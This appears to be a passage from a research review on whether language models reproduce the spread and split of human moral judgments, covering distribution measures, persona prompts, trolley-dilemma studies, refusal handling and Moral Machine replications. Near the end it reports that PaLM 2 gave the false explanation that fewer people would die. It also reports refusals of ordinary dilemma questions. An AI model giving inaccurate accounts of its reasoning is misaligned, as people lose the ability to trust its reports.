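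The pairs also need human raters, since software cannot reliably tell whether a small edit has changed the meaning. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a program that scores similarity in meaning to confirm that its neutralised dilemmas stayed close to the originals (0.90, compared with 0.27 for random pairs). That is sensible when the aim is to preserve meaning, but such a program might also give "to shame him" and "to shave him" a high score.

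The change in wording should make the act worse in some pairs and better in others. In a few pairs, it should leave people's judgment about the same. This happened by accident when Person X drove "a second" instead of "an hour" out of his way for a friend, and people's mean rating only went from 3.14 to 3.01. The most direct score is then the correlation, across pairs, between the signed shifts in the model's ratings and in people's ratings.

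People should rate the vignettes at about the same time as the models do, as in the crash study, and before anyone puts the items online. The 30 rewordings no longer meet this condition. Schröder and colleagues printed them in full with their mean human ratings, so any model trained since may have had both in its training data.

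## Do models reproduce the spread of human ratings?

Suppose 100 people rate an act on a scale from −4 to 4 and all answer 0. Another 100 people rate a second act, and half answer −4 while the other half answer 4. Both acts have a mean rating of 0, so a model that answers 0 to both matches the means exactly, even though nobody in the second group answered 0. Measures calculated from means cannot distinguish the two cases, so a researcher studying disagreement needs one that uses the full distribution of ratings.

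The simplest measure is the model's standard deviation divided by the people's. A ratio of 1 would mean equal spread. In the second group, the squared distances of the people's ratings from their mean add up to 100 × 16 = 1,600, so their standard deviation is the square root of 1,600/99, or 4.02. The model's standard deviation is 0, so the ratio is 0.

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the share of people and the share of model answers at each point on the scale. The model's answers are all at 0, while the second group's are split evenly between the two ends, so the distance is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 1, the largest possible. For a yes/no question, the distance is the gap between the two endorsement rates.

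The Wasserstein distance also measures how far apart the answers are. For two sets of the same size, it is the average gap between answers paired in order from lowest to highest. Every pair here is 4 points apart, so the distance is 4. Some researchers divide it by the length of the scale, which gives 0.5 here, to compare results from scales of different lengths.

The three measures can disagree, even when every group has a mean of 0:

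| Model's answers | People's answers | Ratio of standard deviations | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0 | Half at −4, half at 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| All at 0 | Half at −1, half at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Half at −2, half at 2 | An eighth at −4, three quarters at 0, an eighth at 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only the Wasserstein distance distinguishes the first two rows. In the last row, both groups have a standard deviation of 2, although they have no answer in common.

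Even two samples from the same population will differ. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found that random draws of 30 answers from real survey results differed from the full results by an average total variation distance of 0.115.

### Ten answers from GPT-4o-mini

For each of their 30 vignettes, Schröder and colleagues report the standard deviation of people's ratings and of ten answers from GPT-4o-mini. On the original wordings, the standard deviations average 1.58 for people and 0.17 for the model. Without one vignette, about a man who gives away his coat, the model's average is 0.09.

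| What Person X did | People, mean | People, SD | GPT-4o-mini, mean | GPT-4o-mini, SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed a squad of surrendering enemy troops | −2.49 | 2.37 | −4.00 | 0 |
| Closed the elevator door on an elderly neighbour | −2.36 | 1.78 | −3.47 | 0.19 |
| Helped a colleague jump-start a car and missed the start of a concert | 2.90 | 1.37 | 2.96 | 0.26 |
| Handed a person his coat on a cold day | 3.09 | 1.21 | 3.04 | 2.47 |

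People disagreed about the execution of the troops more than about any other original vignette. With a mean of −2.49, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 1.9 if every rating had been 0 or lower. It did, so some raters must have put the act on the ethical side of the scale, perhaps by misreading it. The model rated the act −4 all ten times. Since no human rating was below −4, the Wasserstein distance equals the difference between the means, 1.51 points.

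On the jump-start vignette, the model's mean is almost exactly right, but its standard deviation is still only a fifth of the human one.

The coat is the exception, since the model's answers varied twice as much as people's. A single answer of −4 among nine that average 3.82 would produce both the mean of 3.04 and the standard deviation of 2.47. One stray reply seems a more likely cause than a range of opinions, and it can make a standard deviation from ten answers unreliable.

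The model's ratings are narrowly spread partly because they are exaggerated, which leaves them little room to vary. With a mean of −3.9, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.9 on this scale. But GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the man who cut off an elder's beard to shame him had a mean of −3.9 and a standard deviation of 0.04, far below that limit.

People disagreed more about the reworded vignettes than about the originals, although the model often rated the two versions similarly. The average standard deviation rose to 2.23 for human ratings and to 0.24 for the model's. People disagreed most about campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners, with a standard deviation of 2.93, compared with 0.07 for the model.

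The near-zero spread may be partly due to the rated examples in the prompt, which steer a model towards estimating a group's average. Ten estimates of the same average should agree closely, so the low spread is not a fault in a model used to predict means. But it does mean that the ten answers can't be treated as ten simulated raters.

### What varies when a model answers again

Human ratings vary because people differ, whereas a model's ratings vary because its output is partly random. *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) compares sampling a model repeatedly to asking one participant the same question repeatedly. The variation in the model's ratings then reflects how strongly its probabilities favour one answer.

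A model can match the standard deviation of human ratings on every vignette and still have hardly any consistently strict or lenient "raters". Suppose that people rate 20 vignettes, with a standard deviation of 1.5 on each. People who are strict about one act tend to be strict about others, so suppose also that their ratings of any two acts correlate at 0.3. Each person's average over the 20 vignettes then has a standard deviation of about 0.87 across people. If a model's answers also have a standard deviation of 1.5 on every vignette, but it answers each vignette in a separate call, grouping its answers into sets of 20, one set per simulated person, gives averages with a standard deviation of only 0.34.

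Abdurahman and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire on six areas of morality 1,000 times and compared the results with those of 3,902 people from 19 populations. Even with settings chosen for maximum variability, the model's variance was 43 to 121 times smaller than people's, so its standard deviation was roughly 7 to 11 times smaller. The correlations between the six areas also differed substantially from the human ones. People from a single country would probably have varied less than this international sample, but differences between countries are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

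### A thousand identical answers

Early studies with older models found the same lack of variety in much larger samples. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) repeated 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project that re-ran published psychology experiments with thousands of people. They collected about 1,000 answers per study from text-davinci-003 at temperature 1. In six of the 14 studies, at least 99% of the runs gave the same answer to a central question, which made the planned statistics impossible to calculate. They called this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered matters of opinion as if they had one right answer.

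In one of the six studies, a company chairman approves a profitable programme and says he does not care whether it harms the environment. When people were asked how much blame he deserves on a seven-point scale, 49% chose the highest level, 24% chose the next one down, and the rest chose lower levels. The model chose the highest level all 520 times. The total variation distance between the human and model ratings is 0.51, since 51% of people chose a lower level. The Wasserstein distance is a little over 0.9 points.

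Some uniform answers changed when the options were reordered. In another version of the story, the programme helps the environment, and over 99% of runs gave the chairman the highest praise. When Park and colleagues reversed the order of the options, 96% gave him no praise at all. In both cases, nearly every run picked the option listed last. But the blame answers stayed near the top of the scale after the same reversal. A researcher who saw only the first set of answers could mistake an effect of option order for a firm judgment.

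Almeida and colleagues then checked whether the effect was limited to that family of models. They had raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.2 because its answers varied very little at the default setting. The table shows the average standard deviation of the answers to each version of a story or question.

| What people and models judged | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Blame for the chairman's harmful programme | 1.32 | 0.30 (average of four) |
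| Praise for the chairman's helpful programme | 1.41 | 0.77 (average of four) |
| Whether a lie is forbidden, permissible or obligatory | 0.53 | GPT-4 0.16, Gemini Pro 0.30 |
| Blame and risk, after seeing one outcome | 1.62 | 0.88 (average of four) |
| Whether someone broke a rule | 1.58 | 1.36 (average of four) |
| How relevant various moral concerns are | 1.23 | Claude 2.1 0.74, GPT-4 0.79, Llama 2 0.92, Gemini Pro 1.59 |

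The models' ratings often varied less than the human ratings, but this depended on the model and the question. The models nearly matched the human spread on rule-breaking, and Gemini Pro exceeded it on the questionnaire in the last row and on praise for the chairman (1.65). Claude 2.1 gave the chairman a praise rating of 3 every time.

A narrow spread also inflates the effect sizes that researchers usually report. Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, divides the gap between two group means by the standard deviation. If a model reproduces a one-point gap exactly but has a standard deviation of 0.88 instead of 1.62, d is 1.14 instead of 0.62. In the experiment on blame and risk after seeing one outcome, the largest d among people was 0.83. The corresponding values for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97, partly because the gaps between their means were also wider.

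### Repeated sampling on divided cases

The most direct way to get a distribution from a model is to ask it many times and count the answers. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,618 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. Each conflict had about 32 verdicts from forum users on average, and the researchers collected as many from each model. They then took the difference between the share of users who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of model answers that did.

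Sampling at temperature 1 brought all ten models closer to the users than temperature 0 did. The gap fell from 0.34 to 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.41 to 0.29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI's o1 had the smallest gap, at 0.23.

The conflicts fall evenly into five bands, from those that split users almost in half to those on which nearly all users agreed, so on average about a quarter of users took the minority side. A rule that ignored the text and always reported a 50–50 split would therefore miss by about 0.25, which is as good as GPT-4o-mini. A rule that always reported the majority's verdict as unanimous would also miss by about 0.25.

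The models' errors resemble those of the second rule. The models came close to the users where nearly everyone agreed, but on the most divided conflicts the OpenAI models missed by about 0.34, and even the best models often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". Chance explains only part of that gap, since two groups of 32 people from an evenly split population would typically differ by about 0.10.

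The users judged the original posts, while the models read retellings that GPT-4o-mini had written to remove traces of the forum. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a conflict can change a model's verdict, which suggests that some of the gap comes from the rewriting. But it is not obvious that the rewriting would make a model's answers more uniform.

Raising the temperature further widens the spread, but a single setting widens it for every vignette, including those about acts that nearly everyone condemns. Sampling does help predict mean ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff found that averaging five random answers predicted human word ratings better than one answer at temperature 0 for all ten models, with an average gain in r of 0.032.

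### Reading the probabilities or asking for percentages

If the answer is a single token, repeated sampling at temperature 1 converges on the model's token probabilities. Reading these probabilities directly saves thousands of calls and removes sampling noise, but it doesn't widen the distribution. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) notes that such probabilities are usually much sharper than human opinion, with most of the weight on a few answers.

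Meister and colleagues compared this method with two others, using prompts that named a group. In one, the model wrote 30 answers in a row, as if drawing them from the group. In the other, it stated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The questions came from opinion surveys and from a new study of which books people would like to read. Some prompts also included the group's real answers to similar questions. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers. A guess that gave every option the same share scored 0.363.

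| Model | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted | 30 answers in a row | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.273 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.469 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic's Opus | – | – | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Unadjusted token probabilities did worse than the blind guess, and a simpler test shows that ignorance of the group was not the only cause. Meister and colleagues told models the probability that a biased coin would land heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated odds. The models came much closer when they wrote out percentages or sequences of 30 flips.

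Stated percentages, however, are a model's estimate of what people think, not a measure of its own variability. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared stated percentages with token probabilities on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, using models from Alibaba, Meta and the Allen Institute for AI. Entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly over the options, averaged 0.77 for people, 0.17 to 0.51 for token probabilities and 0.83 to 0.87 for stated percentages. Token probabilities were therefore far too concentrated, and stated percentages were slightly too spread out. For 37% of the questions, the option with the highest stated percentage was not the one the model was most likely to choose.

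Flat estimates can also score well by accident. OLMo-3.1-32B, one of the three models, was trained on almost no Mongolian text, yet Mongolia ranked second among 66 countries and regions for how closely the model's stated percentages matched people's answers. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolians' answers being spread almost evenly over the options, so that a nearly even estimate fits them whatever the model has learned about the country. Similarly, a model that always states broad disagreement about moral vignettes would score well on contested acts but badly on acts that most people condemn, such as arson.

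Liu and colleagues also tried blending the two distributions. Across six models and three sets of questions, the blend ranked the model's own most likely answer first 95.6% of the time, compared with 71.6% for stated percentages alone. But its average distance from the human answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. None of these tests used normed moral vignettes, so extending the advantage of stated percentages to vignettes is an extrapolation.

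### Simulated people and panels of models

Another way to try to create differences between raters is to give the model a persona on each call, such as a 50-year-old woman with an advanced degree. Park and colleagues tried this with a question that their model had always answered the same way, which was whether a man may push a stranger in front of a trolley to save five people. Seventeen per cent of people had called it permissible. When the personas combined age, race, religion, sex and education at random, the model still called it impermissible in all 982 answers.

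Russo and colleagues had no more success when they gave personas to newer models. Some personas used the ages and genders that forum users had mentioned, and others were inferred from users' past activity on Reddit. The gaps were 0.29 and 0.27, no better than the 0.25 that GPT-4o-mini reached without a persona. Even a model that played such roles perfectly might not gain much, because men, women and different age groups in the Mickelberg ratings largely agreed on which acts were worse. This suggests that much of the disagreement is between people of the same age and sex.

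Personas based on values worked much better. Russo and colleagues extracted the values that users mentioned when explaining their verdicts and sorted them into 60 kinds, such as honesty, autonomy and child welfare. The ten most common values made up 82% of the mentions in the models' explanations but only 35% in people's. For each topic, the team estimated how often people appealed to each value. They then drew a random profile of weighted values for each simulated verdict and prompted the model to judge by it.

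The average gap fell to 0.08, and on the most divided conflicts it fell from 0.31 to 0.05. This is the strongest evidence that a prompt can make a model reproduce human disagreement on moral questions. Profiles built from only the six moral foundations brought no improvement, so the level of detail in the profiles seems to matter. But the value frequencies came from the same body of comments as the human verdicts. The method therefore shows that a model can turn a realistic mix of values into a realistic split, but not that it could predict the split on a subject where nobody had collected people's reasons.

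A panel of different models also produces varied ratings, and its spread is closer in kind to human spread because models differ from one another in stable ways. In Kriegmair and Wulff's study of word ratings, each model's own reactions to particular words accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, about half as much as the judgments that all ten models shared (32.1%). On the Reddit conflicts, though, a panel had a gap of 0.22, barely better than o1 alone, and the gap was still about 0.3 where users were most divided.

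### Training on human answers

Researchers can also train the model itself to reproduce the proportions of people who chose each survey answer. Ordinary training on survey data might teach it only the most common answer. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* reports that Cao and colleagues (2025) used this method to bring models closer to real answers on international surveys, and that Suh and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned models could simulate response distributions accurately. Both results concern surveys. Centaur, which learned from individual choices in psychological experiments, did no better than its parent model on the reworded vignettes, but that test compared means, not spread.

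The method would need the full set of ratings for each vignette, which the published norms of the Moral Foundations Vignettes don't include.

### How much depends on the set-up

With each of these methods, the researcher must choose a model, a temperature, a prompt and perhaps a persona. In *The threat of analytic flexibility*, the psychologist Jamie Cummins measured how much such choices matter. He simulated 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. He did this in 252 ways, combining nine models with different temperatures or reasoning settings, three amounts of personal detail and three ways of presenting the questions.

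To estimate how much two human samples would differ, he repeatedly split the 85 people in half and compared the halves. The table gives Wasserstein distances as a share of the scale's length, with the range that covers 95% of splits or set-ups.

| Questionnaire | Two halves of the human sample | Simulated and real people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people get what they deserve | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.09) | 0.19 (0.04 to 0.36) |
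| Gut feelings | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.05) | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.12) |

Some set-ups came as close to the real answers as a second human sample would, while others were several times further away. How well a set-up fitted one questionnaire was almost unrelated to how well it fitted the other (r = 0.12, which could easily be due to chance). A set-up's success in reproducing the spread of ratings on one published set of vignettes is therefore little evidence that it will do so on another.

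Correlations between answers were equally unstable. Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. With GPT-3.5, one prompt and full personal details, it was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only 85 people, and two random halves of them typically differed by 0.24. But that imprecision does not explain why the same model's correlation falls, rises and falls again as the temperature increases. When Cummins reanalysed a well-known study of simulated survey respondents using 66 alternative set-ups, its match with the human data ranged from r = 0.23 to r = 0.84.

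Adding personal detail is not a safe default either. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models 12 published experiments and scored how well the models' results supported the same conclusions as people's. A detailed backstory raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.50 to 0.67 on experiments about individual reasoning but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 on experiments with strategic games. The scores measure whether an effect appears, not the spread of answers, but researchers add backstories like these to make simulated participants more varied.

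## Do models reproduce the split on trolley-type dilemmas?

On a yes/no dilemma, the endorsement rate gives both the average answer and the split, so a model that always sides with the majority can still be far from the human rates.

A model can agree with the majority on the two best-known trolley dilemmas and still miss the human rates by more than random answers would. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* that 64.61% of their participants accepted diverting the trolley towards one person (the switch) and 26.92% accepted pushing a stranger into its path (the footbridge). A model that always said yes to the switch and no to the push would miss these rates by 35 and 27 points, or 31 on average. A model that chose yes or no with equal probability would miss by 15 and 23 points, or 19 on average. A correlation wouldn't expose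 the problem, because with only two dilemmas any model that says yes more often to the switch has r = 1.

### How many people accept the sacrifice?

The two percentages are rough estimates from 130 people, whom researchers at Kobe University in Japan recruited from the participants in their earlier studies. Of these, 56 were students aged 19 to 28 and 74 were aged 65 to 83. Participants read each dilemma aloud from a screen and rated the sacrifice from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate), and the team counted any rating of 4 or more as acceptance. The standard error is about four points, so another sample of the same kind could easily have put acceptance anywhere from 56% to 73% for the switch and from 19% to 35% for the footbridge.

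The Kobe team was mainly studying persuasion. Each participant rated a dilemma, watched a recording in which ChatGPT argued for the opposite side, and then rated the dilemma again. About 32% changed sides on the switch and 37% on the footbridge. No control group rated the dilemmas twice without watching a recording, so some participants might have changed sides anyway. The rates of 64.61% and 26.92% were measured before the recording.

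Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found higher rates in a much larger sample. They showed 70,000 website visitors drawings of the two outcomes and asked what "the man in blue" should do. Averaged over countries, 81% said he should flip the switch and 51% said he should push the man off the footbridge. In a third case, the loop, 72% said he should divert the trolley onto a side track that curves back towards the five. The trolley stops only because it hits the one person on that track, so his death is the means of saving the five, as on the footbridge, but nobody has to push him.

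The visitors were self-selected and far from typical. Of the about 20,000 who filled in a survey about themselves, three quarters were men, three quarters were younger than 32, and 73% had a college education. Awad and colleagues note that younger generations accept footbridge-type sacrifices more often than older ones, which may help explain the 51%.

| Source of the human rate | Who answered | Question | Switch | Footbridge |
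|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamura and colleagues | 130 younger and older adults in Japan | Is it appropriate? (six-point scale, cut in half) | 65% | 27% |
| Awad and colleagues | 70,000 website visitors in 42 countries | What should the man in blue do? | 81% | 51% |

Other human figures for the footbridge are even lower, at 17% in the Many Labs 2 project and 6% to 14% among the young adults Cellini and colleagues tested on footbridge-type dilemmas.

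The order of the two cases is much more stable than the rates of support. Awad and colleagues found more support for the switch than for the push in all 42 countries, and *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of dilemma research, reports the same result from a separate study of 45 countries. A model that ranks the switch above the push has reproduced the easiest part of the human pattern. A model that always says yes to the switch misses the human rate by 19 points on one estimate and 35 on the other. If it always says no to the push, it misses by 6 to 51 points, and on the highest estimate it disagrees with the majority.

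### Four ways to ask about a trolley

The most careful recent test of models on these two cases began as a replication of a 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl. They had reported that OpenAI's o1-mini gave far more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, accepting the sacrifice more often. Because o1-mini is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, they asked whether more capable models might be more easily swayed by the number of lives saved.

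Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, doubted that one prompt could settle this. The original prompt was "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", with instructions to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. It named the dilemma without describing it, presented the question as a user's request for advice, and always put yes before no, any of which might affect the answer.

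He tested two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, because OpenAI had retired o1-mini. He first repeated the original prompt 1,000 times per model and dilemma. Then he ran four wordings 100 times each:

- **Original:** the 2025 prompt.
- **Reversed:** the same prompt with "No or Yes" in place of "Yes or No".
- **Described:** a full account of the scenario in place of its name.
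- **Permissible:** the question "Is it morally permissible…?" in place of "Should I…?"

The table gives the percentage of yes answers. For the switch, the figures in brackets are the percentages of replies with no clear answer, where this was above 5%. For the footbridge, they are the percentages of outright refusals that Himmelreich reports for the reasoning models.

| Dilemma and model | Original | Reversed | Described | Permissible |
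|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 | 99 |
| Switch, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Switch, o3 | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 |

The apparent difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models disappears in the switch dilemma. GPT-4o-mini does not reason in steps, yet it answered yes every time to the original prompt. GPT-4o answered yes in 99% or 100% of replies when the prompt either described the scenario or asked what was permissible. With those wordings, all four models answered yes between 94% and 100% of the time, well above both human estimates.

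Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's low rate on the original prompt to safety refusals, which he thinks the request for advice triggered. The request alone can't explain the low rate. The version that described the dilemma changed only the opening and still asked for advice, and GPT-4o answered yes 100 times out of 100. The low rate seems to come from asking for advice about a dilemma that the prompt only named.

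On the footbridge dilemma, GPT-4o never said yes, while the two reasoning models said yes between 2% and 71% of the time, depending on the wording. With the described version, o3 said yes 43% of the time, which falls between the Kobe rate and the website rate. With the "permissible" wording, it said yes only 9% of the time. A researcher who tried only the described version could easily have reported that o3 divides much as people do.

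Some of this variation might make sense if "should" and "permissible" mean different things. An act can be permissible without being something a person should do, so models ought to say yes to "permissible" at least as often as to "should." GPT-4o-mini did, but o3 and o3-mini said yes more often to "Should I push?" in the described version than to "Is it morally permissible?" in the other. The two prompts also presented the scenario differently, so this isn't a strict contradiction, but it makes it hard to read the answers as expressions of one settled view.

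On the switch dilemma, GPT-4o-mini said yes even to an extra version of the prompt that swapped the meanings of yes and no. Its 100% yes rate may therefore reflect a bias toward the word "yes" more than a judgment about the dilemma.

Himmelreich also found that a model's answers to the same prompt can change over time, so a reported match with human rates describes one model on one date. On 5 March 2026, GPT-4o said yes to the original switch prompt in 30.3% of 1,000 calls. On 14 March, with the same prompt, settings and model version, it said yes in 14% of 100 calls. The drop is about four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. Pfeffer and colleagues had got 41.5% from the same version of the model. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters or in other software around the model. He had not recorded the code that OpenAI returns with each reply to identify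 its set-up, and he now recommends that everyone do so.

All four of his models date from 2024 or 2025 and come from one company. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, a May 2026 comparison of five newer models, presents the footbridge as the hard case on which their verdicts differ. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the push impermissible because it uses the stranger as a mere means.

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, gave 14 models from six companies a set of puzzles from a popular website, including the original trolley problem. All 14 models chose to pull the lever in that problem, the choice that received 73% of about 15.3 million votes on the site. The instructions required the models to answer without evasion, which keeps refusals out of the results but makes each reply a binary choice.

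### What happens to the refusals

A model's yes rate depends on how the researcher handles replies that contain neither a yes nor a no. The researcher can divide the yes answers by all replies, which counts every refusal as a failure to endorse the act, or drop the unclear replies and divide by the rest. Neither method shows how the model would have answered. The rate could be as low as the yes share of all replies, if every unclear reply had been a no, or as high as that share plus the share of unclear replies, if every one had been a yes.

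The table works this out for three of Himmelreich's results with the original prompt.

| Result | Yes | No | No clear answer | Yes among clear answers | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, switch | 14% | 17% | 69% | 45% | 14% to 83% |
| o3, footbridge | 5% | 40% | 55% | 11% | 5% to 60% |
| o3-mini, footbridge | 2% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 2% to 88% |

GPT-4o's rate on the switch dilemma could be 14% or 45%, depending on the method, and the Kobe figure of 65% is well within the possible range. The data provide almost no evidence about whether the model matches people.

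Excluding refusals can also turn a minority into a majority. In the described footbridge case, o3 said yes to pushing the man in 43% of replies and refused to answer in 30%, so at most 27% were a clear no. Yes therefore made up at least 61% of the clear answers. A paper that excluded refusals without saying so would report that o3 favours pushing the man, even though it endorsed the push in fewer than half of its replies.

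Guessing the missing answers from the others is no safer, because the answers that replace refusals can change with the wording of the prompt. When Himmelreich only reversed the order of yes and no, o3-mini's refusals on the footbridge fell from 86% to 52%, and nearly all the replies that replaced them were no. When he described the scenario instead, the refusals disappeared and 71% of the replies were yes.

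Researchers handle refusals and unclear replies in different ways, and their figures can't be compared without knowing which method each study used. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) used a standard follow-up to refusals that asked the model to pick one of the options. Discarding unclear replies is more common and is reasonable when there are few of them, but a reply such as "it depends" is informative about a dilemma, and people who are torn give it too.

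### Sixty dilemmas and twelve scenarios

*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) used a broader test than two trolley cases, with 60 scenarios from Greene and colleagues' collection. These were the uncorrected versions that Christensen and colleagues later criticised. Some pose no moral question, such as one about whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. The rest are impersonal dilemmas like the switch or personal ones like the footbridge. Thirty people, most of them in the United Kingdom, answered yes or no to every scenario and explained each answer. The team also collected 30 answers per scenario from each of two versions of GPT-3.5, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, at a temperature of 0.7.

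People endorsed the impersonal sacrifices more often than the personal ones, and so did both models. The difference, measured as Cohen's d, was 0.69 for people, 2.23 for text-davinci-002 and 12.11 for text-davinci-003, though the models' narrow spread inflates their figures. Two endorsement rates can differ by at most 100 points, so a d of 12.11 means that text-davinci-003 gave nearly the same set of answers in every run, with a standard deviation of about eight points at most.

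The team also tested whether language models weigh costs and benefits more coldly than people, as is popularly believed. Neither model accepted sacrifices more readily than the human participants overall, and text-davinci-003 accepted fewer of the personal ones.

*The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), the preprint of this study, reported a different result. It found no significant difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas among the human participants, and described the models as more utilitarian than people. The human data apparently did not change between the two versions, since both print the same test statistic (t = 2.8). But the preprint counted only results with p below 0.001 as significant, while the published article uses the ordinary threshold of 0.05. The researchers have since withdrawn the preprint's conclusion that human and model judgments differ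 in this way.

The human rates are also rough, because they rest on 30 answers per scenario. The standard error for an evenly split dilemma is nine percentage points, so the study can detect a broad tendency but not whether a model matches the split on any one story. The team removed answers that committed to neither yes nor no, which left 3,542 of 3,600 answers in the set with text-davinci-002 and 3,420 in the set with text-davinci-003. If the human answers were the same in both sets, text-davinci-003 must have given at least 122 more unclear answers than text-davinci-002.

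*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* covers a more varied set of 12 scenarios, which earlier studies had given to a total of 1,675 Iranians who speak Persian and English. The researchers gave the scenarios to ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet through the ordinary chat window and recorded one choice per model, so a model's rate on each yes/no question can only be 0% or 100%.

| Question | People who said yes | ChatGPT | Claude Sonnet |
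|---|---|---|---|
| Push the stranger off the footbridge? | 36% | No | No |
| Take your son off a ventilator to save five patients? | about 55% | Yes | Yes |
| Move your son to another hospital, though nurses will catch the virus and die? | 47% | No | No |
| Keep money from a lost wallet to pay urgent bills? | 14% in Persian, 18% in English | No | No |
| Lie on a résumé to get a job? | 22% in Persian, 19% in English | No | No |
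| Meet a judge socially to win a case? | 35% in Persian, 48% in English | No | No |

Both models match the majority answer in all six rows, so a count of majority matches would give them a perfect score. Their average error is small for the wallet and the résumé, where most people gave the same answer, but approaches 50 points for the hospital transfer and the judge.

The models did worse when there were three options. In one version of the trolley problem, participants could push the man, flip a switch or do nothing. Among people, 39% did nothing, 34% flipped the switch and 27% pushed. Both models flipped the switch, the second most common choice among people, so the total variation distance from the human answers is 0.66.

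A single reply can't show whether a model would answer differently next time, so the method explains part of models' failure to reproduce the split. Repeated sampling doesn't remove the problem, though, since the gap between models and people that Russo and colleagues found on real-life conflicts widened as people disagreed more.

### Exaggerated preferences in the Moral Machine

The largest body of human data on sacrificial choices comes from the Moral Machine, an online survey with 40 million decisions about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car must kill one of two groups, which differ in features such as age, number, species or whether they are crossing legally. Awad and colleagues took their trolley data from a separate section of the Moral Machine website.

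Researchers summarise the survey with the average marginal component effect. For a given feature, this is the probability of sparing the group that has the feature minus the probability of sparing the group that lacks it. If exactly one group is spared and p is the probability that it is the one with the feature, the effect is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. An effect of 0 means an even split, 0.6 means that people spare the group with the feature 80% of the time, and 1 means that they always do.

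Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 on up to 50,000 of these scenarios. The models' preferences mostly went in the same direction as people's, but GPT-4's in particular were stronger. He excluded replies that picked neither group, which made up about 5% of replies from each GPT model and 20% from the smaller Llama 2 model. He left out a larger Llama 2 model because it gave almost no usable answers.

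bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, extended the test to 52 models. Converted into percentages with the formula above, their rounded figures for GPT-4 look like this:

| Whom to spare | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 80% | over 95% |
| People crossing legally over those crossing illegally | 65% | 80% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 55% | 75% |
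| Women over men | 55% | 70% |
| Fit people over overweight people | 60% | 45% |

People were almost evenly split on whether to save pedestrians or passengers, and on whether to save women or men. GPT-4 clearly preferred the sides that people favored only slightly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes model preferences in these replications as "almost deterministic", whereas human preferences are graded.

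Models have faults other than exaggeration, as the last row shows. GPT-4o models also had a weaker preference than people for sparing the young, with an effect of 0.2 against 0.5, meaning they spared the young in 60% of choices, against 75% for people. PaLM 2 slightly favored saving the smaller group, and when Takemoto asked it why, it often gave the false explanation that fewer people would die.

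Updates brought some models closer to people and moved others further away. Early versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash spared passengers in about 85% of choices, and a later version spared pedestrians at about the same rate. The rate at which people spare passengers lies between those of the earlier and later versions, far from both.

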